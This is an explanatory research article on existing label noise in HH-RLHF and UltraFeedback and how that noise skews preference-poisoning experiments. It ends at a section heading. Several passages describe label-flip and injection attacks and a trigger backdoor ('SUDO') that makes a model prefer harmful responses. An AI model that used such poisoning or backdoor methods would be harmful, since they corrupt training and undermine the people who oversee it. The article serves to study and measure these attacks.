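# Existing label disagreement in public preference datasets and how it distorts poisoning experiments

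## Preference labels, disagreement and label-flip attacks

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a language model to respond as people want. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training then steers the model towards responses like the ones they marked. Anyone who controls the marks therefore has some control over the model, and attacks that exploit this are called preference poisoning. In the simplest attack, the label flip, the attacker reverses which response is marked as better without changing the prompts or responses.

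Collecting new annotations is expensive, so researchers usually simulate the attack. They take a public dataset, flip a share of its labels, train a model on the result and compare it with a model trained on the dataset as released. The released dataset is already noisy because its annotators made mistakes and often disagreed, and few studies measure this noise. Papers commonly call the released version "clean", but "unpoisoned" is a better term because it does not imply that the original labels were all correct.

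### How a label comes about

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that marks one response as preferred. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an example used to instruct annotators, in which a user asks what flights from Dallas to Atlanta cost. In one response, the model quotes a price of $317 for 8 October. In the other, it states that it has no live information, recommends a search engine and guesses a few hundred dollars. The first response looks more useful, but the model made up the price, so annotators should prefer the second.

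That project, at the AI company Anthropic, produced HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"), one of the two public datasets that matter most here. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and at each turn saw two possible responses. Those working on helpfulness chose the more helpful and honest one. Those working on harmlessness tried to provoke the model and chose the *more harmful* response, so the response they passed over is the preferred one for training. Workers could also indicate how strong their preference was. The team dropped the pairs with the weakest preferences, then weighted the rest equally regardless of margin (how much better one response is than the other) and allowed no ties. Rando and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* that a single annotator both wrote the prompt and ranked the responses, so each label is one person's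 opinion.

The other dataset, *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), has no human annotators. Cui and colleagues drew four responses to each prompt from a pool of 17 models and had GPT-4 score every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The preferred response in any pair is the one with the higher average across the four scores, and the difference between the averages preserves the margin of preference. GPT-4 is still only one annotator, though. To reduce randomness in its scores, Cui and colleagues had it score all four responses together, so that its standards would not shift from one to the next.

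### What training does with the labels

Most methods rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns every response a hidden score r, and the chance that an annotator prefers the first response depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(first preferred) = σ(r1 − r2), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Under the model, a score gap of 0 gives the first response a 50% chance of being preferred, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%, so some labels will favor the lower-scoring response. Suppose seven in ten annotators in the pool would prefer the first response. The label probability, η, is then 0.7, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.85. If each annotator labels the pair once, three labels in ten will contradict the majority without any annotator having made a mistake.

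Developers estimate the scores with a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs r. Training minimises a loss that Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, write, for a labelled winner w and loser l, as the average over all pairs of

−log σ(r_w − r_l)

If the reward model scores the winner 3 higher, the loss on that pair is about 0.05. If the label is swapped, the loss rises to about 3.05, and training pushes the model to reverse its ranking. Reward model accuracy, the usual metric, is the share of held-out pairs in which the labelled winner gets the higher score. The held-out labels normally come from the same annotators as the training labels and contain the same kinds of error, so even a reward model that always scored the better response higher would fall short of 100%.

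Two methods use the labels to train the language model. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the expected score while penalising the language model for moving far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It keeps the loss above but replaces each score r with β log(π / π_ref), where π is the probability of the response under the model being trained, π_ref is its probability under a fixed reference model, and β is a constant that controls how close the trained model must stay to the reference.

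Under PPO, a flipped label can affect the language model only through the reward model, which matters when interpreting attack results. Rando and Tramèr found that tampering with 0.5% of the data was enough to mislead their reward models, but the targeted behaviour survived PPO only when they tampered with around 5%.

### Why annotators disagree

Two annotators, or an annotator and a model, disagree when they choose different responses in the same pair. Disagreement has at least four sources, only some of which involve a mistake.

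In the simplest case, an annotator slips by clicking the wrong button, losing concentration or misreading a response, so the label does not express their actual preference. Slips can affect any pair, including pairs where one response is clearly better.

Unclear instructions lead annotators to make a considered judgement about the wrong question. Bai and colleagues tried asking crowdworkers to provoke harmful behaviour while also picking the *least* harmful response, which confused some workers and caused data collection errors. When the prompt itself is vague, annotators can disagree without misunderstanding anything. If a user tells the model to pretend to be a database server, one response may describe itself as a server and another may print a command line. Both are fair readings of the prompt.

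In a near-tie, the two responses are about equally good and the label is close to random. A second annotator, or the same one a week later, could easily reverse it. Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences, which removes the near-ties that workers recognised. It cannot remove near-ties where one worker was confident and another would have been equally confident in the opposite choice.

Finally, annotators disagree because they want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which several annotators judged every pair. After setting aside cases where everyone's preference was slight, they found that annotators split on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of the divided pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Response length was the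 most common cause, at 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and annotators differed over which answer they preferred. Other disagreements were about formatting, literary taste, or whether the model should have refused a request. Sorting the pairs also required judgement, and the researchers' agreement with one another on the causes was about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

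Zhang and colleagues also have an "errors" category, which covers 14% of the divided pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. It is for mistakes in the *responses*, such as invented facts, which one annotator catches and another misses or does not mind. The taxonomy has no category for misclicks. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, therefore go a little too far when they take these figures to mean that pure annotation error explains less than a quarter of the disagreement. The taxonomy gives good evidence that most disagreement has a sensible cause, but much weaker evidence about how common annotators' slips are.

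Xu and colleagues would call a label an error only if it was given for an invalid reason, such as a slip or a misread instruction, and not if it reflects a difference of taste. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that whether disagreement counts as error depends on the task. Counting how often the name Susan occurs in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is noise. Deciding whether a sentence is sexist draws on the annotator's own beliefs, so disagreement is information worth keeping. Choosing the better of two chatbot responses can fall anywhere between these two cases, depending on the prompt.

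For a poisoning study, the existing error rate, ε, is the share of labels that contradict a stated reference judgement before anyone tampers with the data. The reference might be a majority of annotators, a panel of experts or a strong model. A figure for ε means little unless the reference is given, because a majority vote counts every sincere minority opinion as an error, while an expert check on factual prompts alone would leave out matters of taste.

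When a dataset has only one label per pair, an annotator's slip, a random guess, a firmly held minority view and an attacker's flip all appear as the same reversed label.

### Kinds of tampering

The simplest way to tamper with preference labels is to flip them at random. Shen and colleagues swap the winner and loser of each pair with a fixed probability p, the flip rate. These flips don't target particular pairs, so they resemble careless annotation more than sabotage, and researchers often use them as a baseline for more harmful attacks.

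In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses which pairs to flip in order to push the model towards a particular behaviour. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, imagine a malicious software platform that searches a customer's dataset for pairs involving hate speech and reverses the labels on some or all of them. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, treat the selection as a mathematical problem. They write the label in the DPO loss as +1 or −1, so a flip changes its sign, and show for a simplified class of models that each flip shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learnt so far. The size of the shift depends on how different the two responses are in the features the model uses, so two attacks with the same flip rate can differ greatly in their effect on the model.

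Injection adds newly written pairs to the dataset and leaves the existing labels unchanged. Flipping keeps the dataset the same size and limits the attacker to responses already in it. In earlier attacks that Entezami and Naseh review, one group of researchers injected pairs that biased the reward model towards text containing chosen keywords, and another injected a small number of pairs that favoured lists, bold type and emojis.

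Any of these can come with a trigger, a string that switches the model to the attacker's behaviour when it appears in a prompt. Rando and Tramèr added the word "SUDO" to the end of prompts in HH-RLHF and reversed the labels of those pairs, so that the model would learn to prefer harmful responses after that word and behave normally otherwise. In most runs they picked the pairs at random. In others they picked the pairs with the clearest difference in harmfulness, or only pairs on one topic, such as murder, and both methods misled the reward model about as well as random selection. Even when the pairs are picked at random, the flips are not strictly random, because the trigger gives them all the same aim. Rando and Tramèr assume the attacker is an annotator who writes new prompts, which is closer to injection. Their experiment simulates this by altering pairs that other people wrote and labelled,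 so any errors in the original labels also affect the experiment.

### Same flip rate, different starting point

Poisoning experiments often assume that the starting data are correct. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) begins from "a clean preference dataset" and judges each defence by how far the resulting model ends up from one trained on the unflipped labels, which scores a perfect zero by construction. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the flips, but the datasets include HH-RLHF and a version of UltraFeedback, and the distance from a model trained on those labels doesn't measure how well a model matches what people wanted.

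Entezami and Naseh's "clean" reward models agreed with the held-out labels on only about two-thirds of pairs, though the models were small, which may explain some of the disagreement. Shen and colleagues plot the released datasets as having no noise, but later suggest, based on their reward models' uncertainty, that HH-RLHF may have had more noise than the others from the start.

Two hypothetical studies each use 10,000 preference pairs and reverse 500 labels at random, a flip rate of 5%. In study A, 600 labels already contradicted the reference judgement before the flips, so ε is 6%. In study B, 3,700 did, so ε is 37%, which is roughly the rate for HH-RLHF if every disagreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers counts as an error. In this example, reward model accuracy drops by three points in A and by half a point in B.

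Study B's training method may be more robust. More of B's flips may also have landed on labels that were already wrong, and so corrected them, or B's reward model may have learnt so little from its labels that the flips could do little further damage. B's test labels may have been too unreliable for the harm to show. If B had shown the larger drop instead, the attack might look stronger there, even though existing errors had already brought the model close to failure and the 500 flips added only the last of the damage.

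Both studies would report "5% of labels flipped", but readers could not tell from that figure or the two drops in accuracy which explanation is right. They would need to estimate ε for the dataset and then calculate how many wrong labels the 500 reversals actually added.

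## Estimating the noise already in HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback

HH-RLHF has only one label per pair, so researchers can't tell from the dataset alone how often its annotators disagreed or made mistakes. They have to compare its labels with another source, such as a second group of people, a set of reward models or a classifier's predictions. UltraFeedback has the same limitation, though its labels come from GPT-4 instead of crowdworkers. Published estimates range from a few percent to nearly 40%, largely because each method compares the labels with a different reference and so measures a different noise rate ε.

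### Asking people to judge the pairs again

The agreement rate usually cited for HH-RLHF comes from Bai and colleagues, who report "poor average agreement (about 63%)" between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers, low compared with similar projects of the time. They measured it on about 320 pairs from the held-out test data. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 58% to 68%. The sample may also have been unusually hard. Anthropic's reward model was several points less accurate on these pairs than on the full test set, and Bai and colleagues suspect a poor subsample. If they are right, 63% is too low for the dataset as a whole.

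Low agreement in HH-RLHF is unsurprising given how Anthropic recruited workers. It did not screen them for agreement with its researchers or with each other. Instead, it spot-checked their writing, on the theory that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge well. Roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data, and Anthropic chose which workers to keep mainly from that group. Any estimate of ε for HH-RLHF is therefore mostly an average over a few heavy contributors, and one person's habits may affect thousands of labels.

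Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, collected fresh labels for 720 HH-RLHF pairs, half from the helpful part of the dataset and half from the harmless part. Their 33 annotators, recruited through a graduate computer science course, had an hour of training but no fixed definition of quality. Two annotators judged each pair, and either could answer that neither response was better. They gave the same answer on 59% of pairs. On 22%, one picked a response and the other had no preference, and on the remaining 19% they picked opposite responses.

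HH-RLHF has no ties, so these numbers need adjusting before they can be compared with Anthropic's 63%. About 20% of the individual answers were "no preference", which implies that both annotators abstained on roughly 9% of pairs. If everyone who abstained had chosen at random instead, the two annotators would have agreed on about 65% of pairs. That is close to Anthropic's figure, even though the annotators were different people working years later. It shows how hard the pairs are to judge, but it is not a direct test of the released labels, because it compares the new annotators with each other.

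The same students also scored each response on its own from 1 to 5, at a different time and in a different order. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that a student's two scores implied the same choice the student had made directly 60% of the time, hardly more often than two different students agreed on a direct choice. Part of the mismatch comes from the format, since an annotator can give two responses a 3 but still prefer one when forced to choose. The mismatch is still a reason not to treat a single label as the annotator's fixed opinion.

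When Dsouza and Kovatchev dropped the 13% of pairs on which the annotators were furthest apart, the share given the same answer rose from 59% to 67%, and the share given opposite answers fell from 19% to 7%. Removing disagreements always raises agreement, so these changes are little evidence that the remaining labels are correct.

### From agreement to error

An agreement rate has to be converted before it can serve as ε. Suppose every pair has a right answer and two annotators each miss it with probability ε, independently of one another. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

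P(agree) = (1 − ε)² + ε² = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε)

Setting this to 0.63 and solving for ε gives

ε = (1 − √(2 × 0.63 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.25

Under these assumptions, the crowdworkers and the researchers each mislabel a quarter of pairs. If we treat the researchers' labels as correct by definition, every disagreement is a crowdworker error and ε is 0.37. If the researchers are wrong on 10% of pairs, the crowdworkers' error rate is (0.37 − 0.10) / (1 − 2 × 0.10), or about 0.34. Because of sampling uncertainty, the 0.25 could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.30, and the 0.37 anywhere from 0.32 to 0.42.

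The formula assumes that all pairs are equally hard, which is false. At the opposite extreme, 26% of pairs would be so clear that nobody ever mislabels them, and labels on the other 74% would be coin tosses. Two annotators would then agree on all the clear pairs and half of the others, which again gives 26% + 37% = 63%, but a label would contradict the reference on the other half of the coin tosses, or 37% of the whole dataset. These two cases are the limits, so 63% agreement is compatible with any ε from 0.25 to 0.37, as long as the two annotators are equally reliable and neither does worse than chance on any pair.

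Independence is the more dangerous assumption, because mistakes that annotators share raise agreement and so lower the noise estimate. Bai and colleagues did not expect crowdworkers to check facts, and noticed that they often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work. Two annotators who never click the link will both choose the response with the invented address, and the formula will treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy even though the label is wrong. Adding more annotators with the same habit would not reveal the error.

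### What several labels per pair add

Repeated labels can at least show how disagreement is spread across pairs. In the example above, with agreement fixed at 63%, equally hard pairs and a mixture of clear pairs and coin tosses look the same if there are only two labels per pair. Four labels per pair would begin to distinguish them, because about 21% of the equally hard pairs would split two against two, compared with about 28% of pairs in the mixture.

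Zhang and colleagues had labels of this kind from four annotators for each of about 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, and from three to five for each of about 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. Chance-corrected agreement was only 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2. MultiPref also had a larger share of pairs with a split (39% against 24%). But HelpSteer2 had a larger share of pairs where some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other (15% against 11%). A single agreement figure does not distinguish mild disagreement from strong disagreement, which are different kinds of noise.

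The labels also give an estimate of η for each pair, such as 0.75 when three of four annotators prefer the first response. When annotators split evenly, there is no majority, so it makes little sense to call either label the error. HH-RLHF presumably contains pairs of both kinds, but it includes only one annotator's label for each pair.

Noise estimates also depend on which version of a dataset is used. HelpSteer2's public release leaves out the pairs with the highest disagreement, about 2,000 of the 12,000, and Zhang and colleagues had to restore them for their analysis. An estimate based on the release alone would be too low. Neither dataset's rates apply directly to HH-RLHF, which used different prompts, different annotators and weaker models, but they make it unlikely that Anthropic's 37% disagreement consists mainly of careless errors.

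### Using reward models as the reference

Re-annotation is slow, but reward models can score a whole dataset with little effort. Even their ordinary test results limit how much noise there can be. The share of labels that contradict the annotators' majority cannot exceed a reward model's error rate on held-out data, because even an ideal reward model would get all of those labels wrong.

The highest accuracy that Cui and colleagues list for the helpful part of HH-RLHF is 72.0%, for a reward model that Meta built on its 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model. So at most about 28% of the labels in that part contradict what most of the crowdworkers would have said. The true share could be a little higher, because the person who labelled a pair also wrote the prompt, and a model might in principle learn to recognise a prolific worker's style and predict that worker's personal taste.

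A limit of 28% and an estimate of 37% can both be correct, because the first compares labels with the crowdworkers' own majority and the second compares them with the judgments of Anthropic's researchers, whose preferences may have differed from the crowd's. The poor subsample may also explain some of the gap. Bai and colleagues found that their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it had learnt from crowdworkers' labels. One would expect this if some of the errors are random, because training on many labels averages them out.

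Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, checked the human labels in HH-RLHF against eight reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a public test of reward models. For each pair, they counted how many models scored the labelled winner above the loser. All eight agreed with the label on 37.07% of pairs, four to seven on 37.16%, one to three on 18.66%, and none on 7.11%. At least five of the eight models therefore disagreed with the label on about 26% of pairs.

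Most of the committee disagreed with the label on 21% of the helpful pairs in HH-RLHF but on 39% of the harmless pairs. A poisoning study that uses only the harmless part probably starts from a higher noise level than one that uses the whole dataset, and a single figure for HH-RLHF will not describe it well.

Some of the labels that all eight models opposed are clearly wrong. When a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the chosen response suggested talking to the dog and letting it say what it needs, while the rejected one suggested a large bed, a throw pillow and toys. Where one to three models agreed with the label, the better answer is often less obvious. For example, when a user asked which breed of dog is the smallest, the assistant admitted in one response to not knowing much about dogs and asked in the other whether the user had a particular dog in mind.

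Yeh and colleagues then had three people re-label 160 pairs, 40 from each level of committee support, with the options "both are good" and "both are bad" as well as a preference. These annotators agreed with a label more often when more reward models had agreed with it, which suggests that the committee's votes are related to quality. Among the pairs where no reward model agreed with the original label and most of the new annotators also opposed it, Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% to plain mislabelling. Even if that share held for every pair with no reward model support, mislabelled pairs in that group would make up at most about 4.5% of the dataset. This estimate rests on at most 40 pairs and leaves out the mislabelling that surely exists among pairs with some support, but it suggests that plain mislabelling accounts for a small part of the 26%.

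Much of the rest is less clear-cut. In the harmless part, the new annotators often marked both responses as bad, an option that neither the original crowdworkers nor the reward models had. Annotators disagreed with one another mainly because some questions depend on personal taste, because they had different ideas of what counts as helpful or harmless, and because they applied different thresholds for the same idea.

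The committee also makes mistakes. If its majority is wrong on 10% of pairs, independently of the labels, the same correction as before turns 26% disagreement into an ε of about 0.20. Preferences shared by the models would also distort the estimate, and this kind of correction can't fix that. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favour one response about as strongly on pairs that divide annotators as on pairs where annotators agree. On MultiPref pairs that most annotators called a tie, the Skywork reward model gave the response it scored higher an average 76% chance of being preferred, compared with 84% on pairs with an agreed winner. So when eight reward models unanimously disagree with a label, the label may be wrong, or the pair may be a matter of taste on which the models happen to share a preference.

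A third use of reward models is to find the labels they fail to learn. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined an open reward model before and after its developers added HH-RLHF to its training data. Before this training, the model contradicted 43% of the dataset's 160,800 labels. Afterwards it contradicted 26%, including 8% of pairs that it had previously scored in line with the label. Revel and colleagues also derived preferences from GPT-4's ratings of how helpful and harmless each response was. These preferences matched the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with the label both times, but on only 34% of those where it contradicted the label both times.

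That pattern is good evidence that many of the unlearnt labels are doubtful, but weaker evidence that the error rate is 26%. The reward model had only 435 million parameters and may have failed on pairs that a larger one would have learnt. The match with Yeh and colleagues' 26% is probably a coincidence, because one figure depends on how well a small model fits its training data and the other on where a committee divides.

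### Why a flagged item is not a wrong label

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most precise-looking estimates. It uses Cleanlab, an open-source library for finding suspicious labels, to estimate the noise in five datasets. Cleanlab flagged 38.97% of HH-RLHF, 47.77% of SHP (which infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments), 6.09% of UltraFeedback, 3.58% of HelpSteer (a predecessor of HelpSteer2) and 1.44% of PKU-SafeRLHF (a safety dataset). These figures don't establish that HH-RLHF has over six times UltraFeedback's rate of wrong labels, because a flagged label is only suspected to be wrong.

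Cleanlab flags an item when a classifier trained without that item's label confidently predicts a different one. The share of items flagged therefore depends on how well the classifier can predict labels from the text it gets, as well as on how many labels are wrong.

In this case the text was almost certainly a single response, without the one it was compared with. Pan and colleagues list HH-RLHF as having 321,600 items, exactly twice its 160,800 pairs, and their method scores responses one at a time. They most likely labelled every preferred response as good and every other response as bad. They do not confirm this in Appendix C.2, where they name Cleanlab as the tool for estimating noise but give no settings for it and do not mention HH-RLHF or SHP. In Appendix C.1, they explain only how they prepared the other three datasets.

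Judging responses singly produces apparent errors even when every preference label is correct. Suppose each pair contains two responses drawn at random, and the annotator always picks the better one. In a quarter of pairs, both responses fall below the median, so the winner does too. A judge who could assess each response's quality perfectly, but couldn't see its rival, would call that winner bad. In another quarter, both responses are above the median, and the judge would call the loser good. The judge would therefore contradict 25% of the labels, even though the labels and the judge's assessments are all correct. Cleanlab would flag fewer, because it ignores the less confident contradictions, but it would still flag some.

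HH-RLHF is an even harder case because the two responses in a pair follow the same conversation. Most of the text in the two items is therefore identical, and a classifier that sees them separately has little information to tell them apart. As its predictions get closer to random guesses, the flagged share tends towards 50%. The 47.77% for SHP is close to what a classifier would produce if it could hardly predict the labels.

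The harmless part contains many preferred responses that look bad on their own. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 conversations that ended with the response marked as less harmful. The model refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful in only 11.8% of them. In 44.5% the response was harmless because the model had failed in some way, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense, and in 43.7% it was actually harmful. They did not dispute the crowdworkers' choices, since the rejected response could well have been worse. The label on such a pair can therefore be correct even though the preferred response is not a good example of a safe answer. Cleanlab might flag the label, but reversing it would make the data worse.

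The low figures need the same care. For UltraFeedback, Pan and colleagues took one overall score per response and split the responses at the median, so the 6.09% measures how predictable high and low scores are. It doesn't measure disagreement about which of two responses is better. For PKU-SafeRLHF, they used a rating of how severe the harm is, which a classifier can often read from the text. Their main experiments treated these split scores as the truth, flipped up to 20% of them, and used the unaltered test labels as "reliable oracles". The experiments therefore assume that the original labels contain no noise, although the paper begins by measuring the noise in public data.

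Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, found and corrected errors in an average of 6.16% of labels across 11 safety datasets, some of them built from Anthropic's harmless data. This shows that human safety labels contain real mistakes, but the average should not be quoted as the error rate of HH-RLHF's preference pairs, because the study again focused on whether a single comment or conversation is safe, and some of the datasets are unrelated to Anthropic.

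### How GPT-4's scores become an UltraFeedback label

UltraFeedback began as a set of ratings for 255,864 responses to 63,967 prompts. GPT-4 scored each response on four aspects and also gave it an overall score. For the overall score, it saw one response at a time and wrote a critique with advice for improvement. Anyone who builds preference pairs from these ratings has to decide which scores to use and which responses to pair.

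Four responses per prompt give six possible pairs, or 383,802 pairs in total. Cui and colleagues used the average of the four aspect scores and counted only 340,025. The missing 11% are presumably ties, which would make exact ties fairly common even when four scores are averaged.

Many later studies use a different version, made to train the chat model Zephyr-7B. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), the response with the highest score becomes the preferred one, and one of the other three is chosen at random as the rejected one. This gives about 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs. The scores used are the overall scores from the critiques, and some of them were badly wrong.

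Staff at Argilla, a company that makes data curation tools, found the fault by sorting the preferred responses by rating and reading the top ones. According to dvilasuero's description of Argilla's Notus model, some responses had a scathing critique but a very high score, usually a perfect 10. The team first found hundreds of these cases and later determined that the problem affected about 2,000.

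Two thousand faulty scores affect less than 1% of responses, but they could affect a larger share of pairs. A response with a false 10 will nearly always have the highest score of its four, so it becomes the preferred response. If each faulty score belongs to a different prompt, about 3% of pairs could be affected. Most of those pairs would be labeled the wrong way round, whichever response was randomly drawn as the rejected one, because GPT-4's own critique of the preferred response was strongly negative.

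Argilla avoided the fault by building a new version from the average of the four aspect scores. According to dvilasuero, this changed the preferred response for about half of the prompts. The choice of scores therefore changes far more of the dataset than the fault did. This does not mean that half of the original labels were wrong, because a small change in the scoring rule can swap the two best responses when they are close, and the new pair may not contain the same two responses.

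The evidence on which scores are better is mixed. Cui and colleagues trained otherwise identical reward models on the overall scores and on the averages, and tested them on four sets of human preferences. The models were almost equally accurate on three. On the fourth, which compares answers to questions, the averages gave 65.2% accuracy and the overall scores 62.0%. They suggest that scoring the four responses together may have helped the averages.

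Argilla has since published further versions. One removes prompts that also appear in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Another keeps all three rejected responses instead of drawing one at random, so a single overrated response can produce three wrong labels. Errors in that version therefore come in clusters, which ε alone doesn't describe. If a paper says only that it used "binarised UltraFeedback", readers can't tell which version's noise level to look up.

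### Consistent labels can share a bias

When a single model provides the labels, we can measure its agreement with itself by having it label the same data twice. Suppose GPT-4 did this for every UltraFeedback pair and chose the same response 95% of the time. The agreement formula would then give an ε of under 3%. Now suppose GPT-4 also has a systematic bias, such as a preference for long, confident answers, that leads it to choose the wrong response on 20% of pairs. It would make the same mistakes on both passes, so agreement would remain at 95%, but the real error rate would be about 22%.

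Using a different model as the second annotator helps only if its biases are different. Dsouza and Kovatchev compared several language models of up to 8 billion parameters on their 720 pairs, counting the response to which a model assigned the higher probability as its choice. The models agreed strongly with one another, with a chance-corrected score above 0.8 for all but one of the combinations tested, but only moderately with the human annotators. Hardly any of the pairs on which two models disagreed were pairs on which two people had disagreed.

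*Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 workshop paper, compares UltraFeedback's labels with the choices of three other scorers on 500 random pairs from the binarised data. A newer Skywork reward model, trained without UltraFeedback, agreed with the labels on 73.0% of pairs, and ArmoRM, another general-purpose reward model, agreed on 74.6%. A component of ArmoRM that rates only safety agreed on 45.2%. The paper concludes that the labels reflect one particular compromise between helpfulness and safety rather than general quality.

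The safety result is only weak evidence that the labels favour less safe responses, since chance alone would produce a result at least that far from 50% in about three samples out of a hundred. Many UltraFeedback prompts also raise no safety question, and a safety score is not a sensible way to choose between, say, two summaries of an article. The 27% disagreement with Skywork is more useful because that model was not trained on the same labels. The figure still combines GPT-4's errors, Skywork's errors and near-ties, but it is more than four times Pan and colleagues' 6.09% and comes from comparing actual pairs.

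The same caution applies to comparisons between the two datasets. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on UltraFeedback alone, and it agreed with 66.7% of the human labels in the helpful part of HH-RLHF. We can't tell from this figure which dataset is closer to what people want, because the disagreements could come from crowdworkers' errors, biases that the reward model inherited from GPT-4, or its difficulty with conversations unlike those it was trained on.

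### Which figure to use

| Dataset and estimate | Method | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: ε ≈ 0.37 | Bai and colleagues: researchers re-judged about 320 pairs; researchers taken as right | Share of labels that Anthropic's researchers would reverse, give or take 0.05 |
| HH-RLHF: ε ≈ 0.25 | Same data; both sides equally fallible, all pairs equally hard | Lowest error rate that fits 63% agreement, unless the two sides share mistakes or the sample was unusually hard |
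| HH-RLHF: about 65% agreement | Dsouza and Kovatchev: two new annotators on 720 pairs, adjusted here for ties | How hard the pairs are; not a check of the released labels |
| HH-RLHF, helpful part: ε ≤ 0.28 | Best reward model accuracy listed by Cui and colleagues | Limit on the share of labels that contradict most crowdworkers |
| HH-RLHF: 26% (helpful 21%, harmless 39%) | Yeh and colleagues: label opposed by most of eight reward models | Label errors, model errors and matters of taste combined |
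| HH-RLHF: 26% | Revel and colleagues: labels a small reward model did not learn | Doubtful labels plus the model's own limits |
| HH-RLHF: 39%; UltraFeedback: 6% | Pan and colleagues: items flagged by Cleanlab | How poorly a classifier predicts labels for single responses; not an ε for pairs |
| UltraFeedback, overall-score version: up to about 3% | Faulty scores reported by dvilasuero, converted here to pairs | Labels reversed by one known fault |
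| UltraFeedback, binarised: 27% | *Helpful or Safe?*: Skywork re-scored 500 pairs | Disagreement with one independent reward model |
| MultiPref: 39%; HelpSteer2: 24% | Zhang and colleagues: several annotators per pair | Pairs with a real split; mostly not errors |

ε should be measured against the judgments of whoever will evaluate the trained model. If people like Anthropic's researchers will decide whether a model trained on HH-RLHF behaves well, 0.37 is the natural starting point. If no group has a special claim to be right, experimenters should run their calculations at both 0.25 and 0.37, and a conclusion that holds at only one value is not secure. Experimenters who use only the harmless part should also try a higher value, since Yeh and colleagues found almost twice as much disagreement there as in the helpful part.

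Reward model accuracy needs a different figure because it is limited by how often crowdworkers disagree with their own majority, regardless of what the researchers think. For the helpful part of HH-RLHF, that rate is at most 0.28. Using 0.37 here would imply that no reward model can exceed 63% accuracy, and several already have.

For UltraFeedback, a study that judges its results with GPT-4 or a similar model can justify a low ε, perhaps 0.05, because the judge shares many of the labels' biases. This value is a working assumption, not a measurement. If people will judge the results, ε is unknown. A range from 0.05 to 0.27 is reasonable for calculations, but the upper end comes from another model, and the true value could be higher if both models share a bias.

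None of these figures should be used to decide whether a *particular* label is wrong, which requires separate methods. Where a conclusion depends heavily on ε, a new sample is better than any number in the table. Re-labelling 1,000 pairs from the exact version used in the experiment would estimate the agreement rate to within about three percentage points. Having at least two new annotators label each pair, with the option of "no preference", would also help separate mistakes from near-ties.

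## Calculating what a flip does to labels that are already noisy

Studies A and B each flipped 500 of their 10,000 labels, but the number of wrong labels rose by less than 500 in each because some flips corrected existing errors.

### The combined error rate

Suppose the experimenter flips each label with probability p, whether or not it is correct. A label can then end up wrong in two ways. Either it was right and the experimenter flipped it, which has probability (1 − ε)p, or it was wrong and the experimenter left it alone, which has probability ε(1 − p). Adding the two gives the combined error rate:

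ε' = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + p − 2εp

In study A, where ε is 6%, about 470 of the 500 flips make a correct label wrong and 30 correct a wrong one, so the number of wrong labels rises from 600 to 1,040 and the error rate from 6% to 10.4%. In study B, where ε is 37%, about 315 flips make a correct label wrong and 185 correct a wrong one, so the number of wrong labels rises from 3,700 to 3,830 and the error rate from 37% to 38.3%. The same flip rate adds 4.4 percentage points of error in A but only 1.3 in B.

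Each random flip adds 1 − 2ε wrong labels on average, which is 0.88 in A and 0.26 in B. If ε were 50%, the labels would already be random, and further flips would not change the expected number of wrong labels.

The result is sensitive to the estimate of ε. At 0.25, the lower estimate for HH-RLHF, a 5% flip rate adds 2.5 points, almost twice as much as at 0.37. Over the range suggested above for UltraFeedback, the same flip rate adds from 4.5 points at an ε of 0.05 to 2.3 points at 0.27.

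### Absolute and proportional damage

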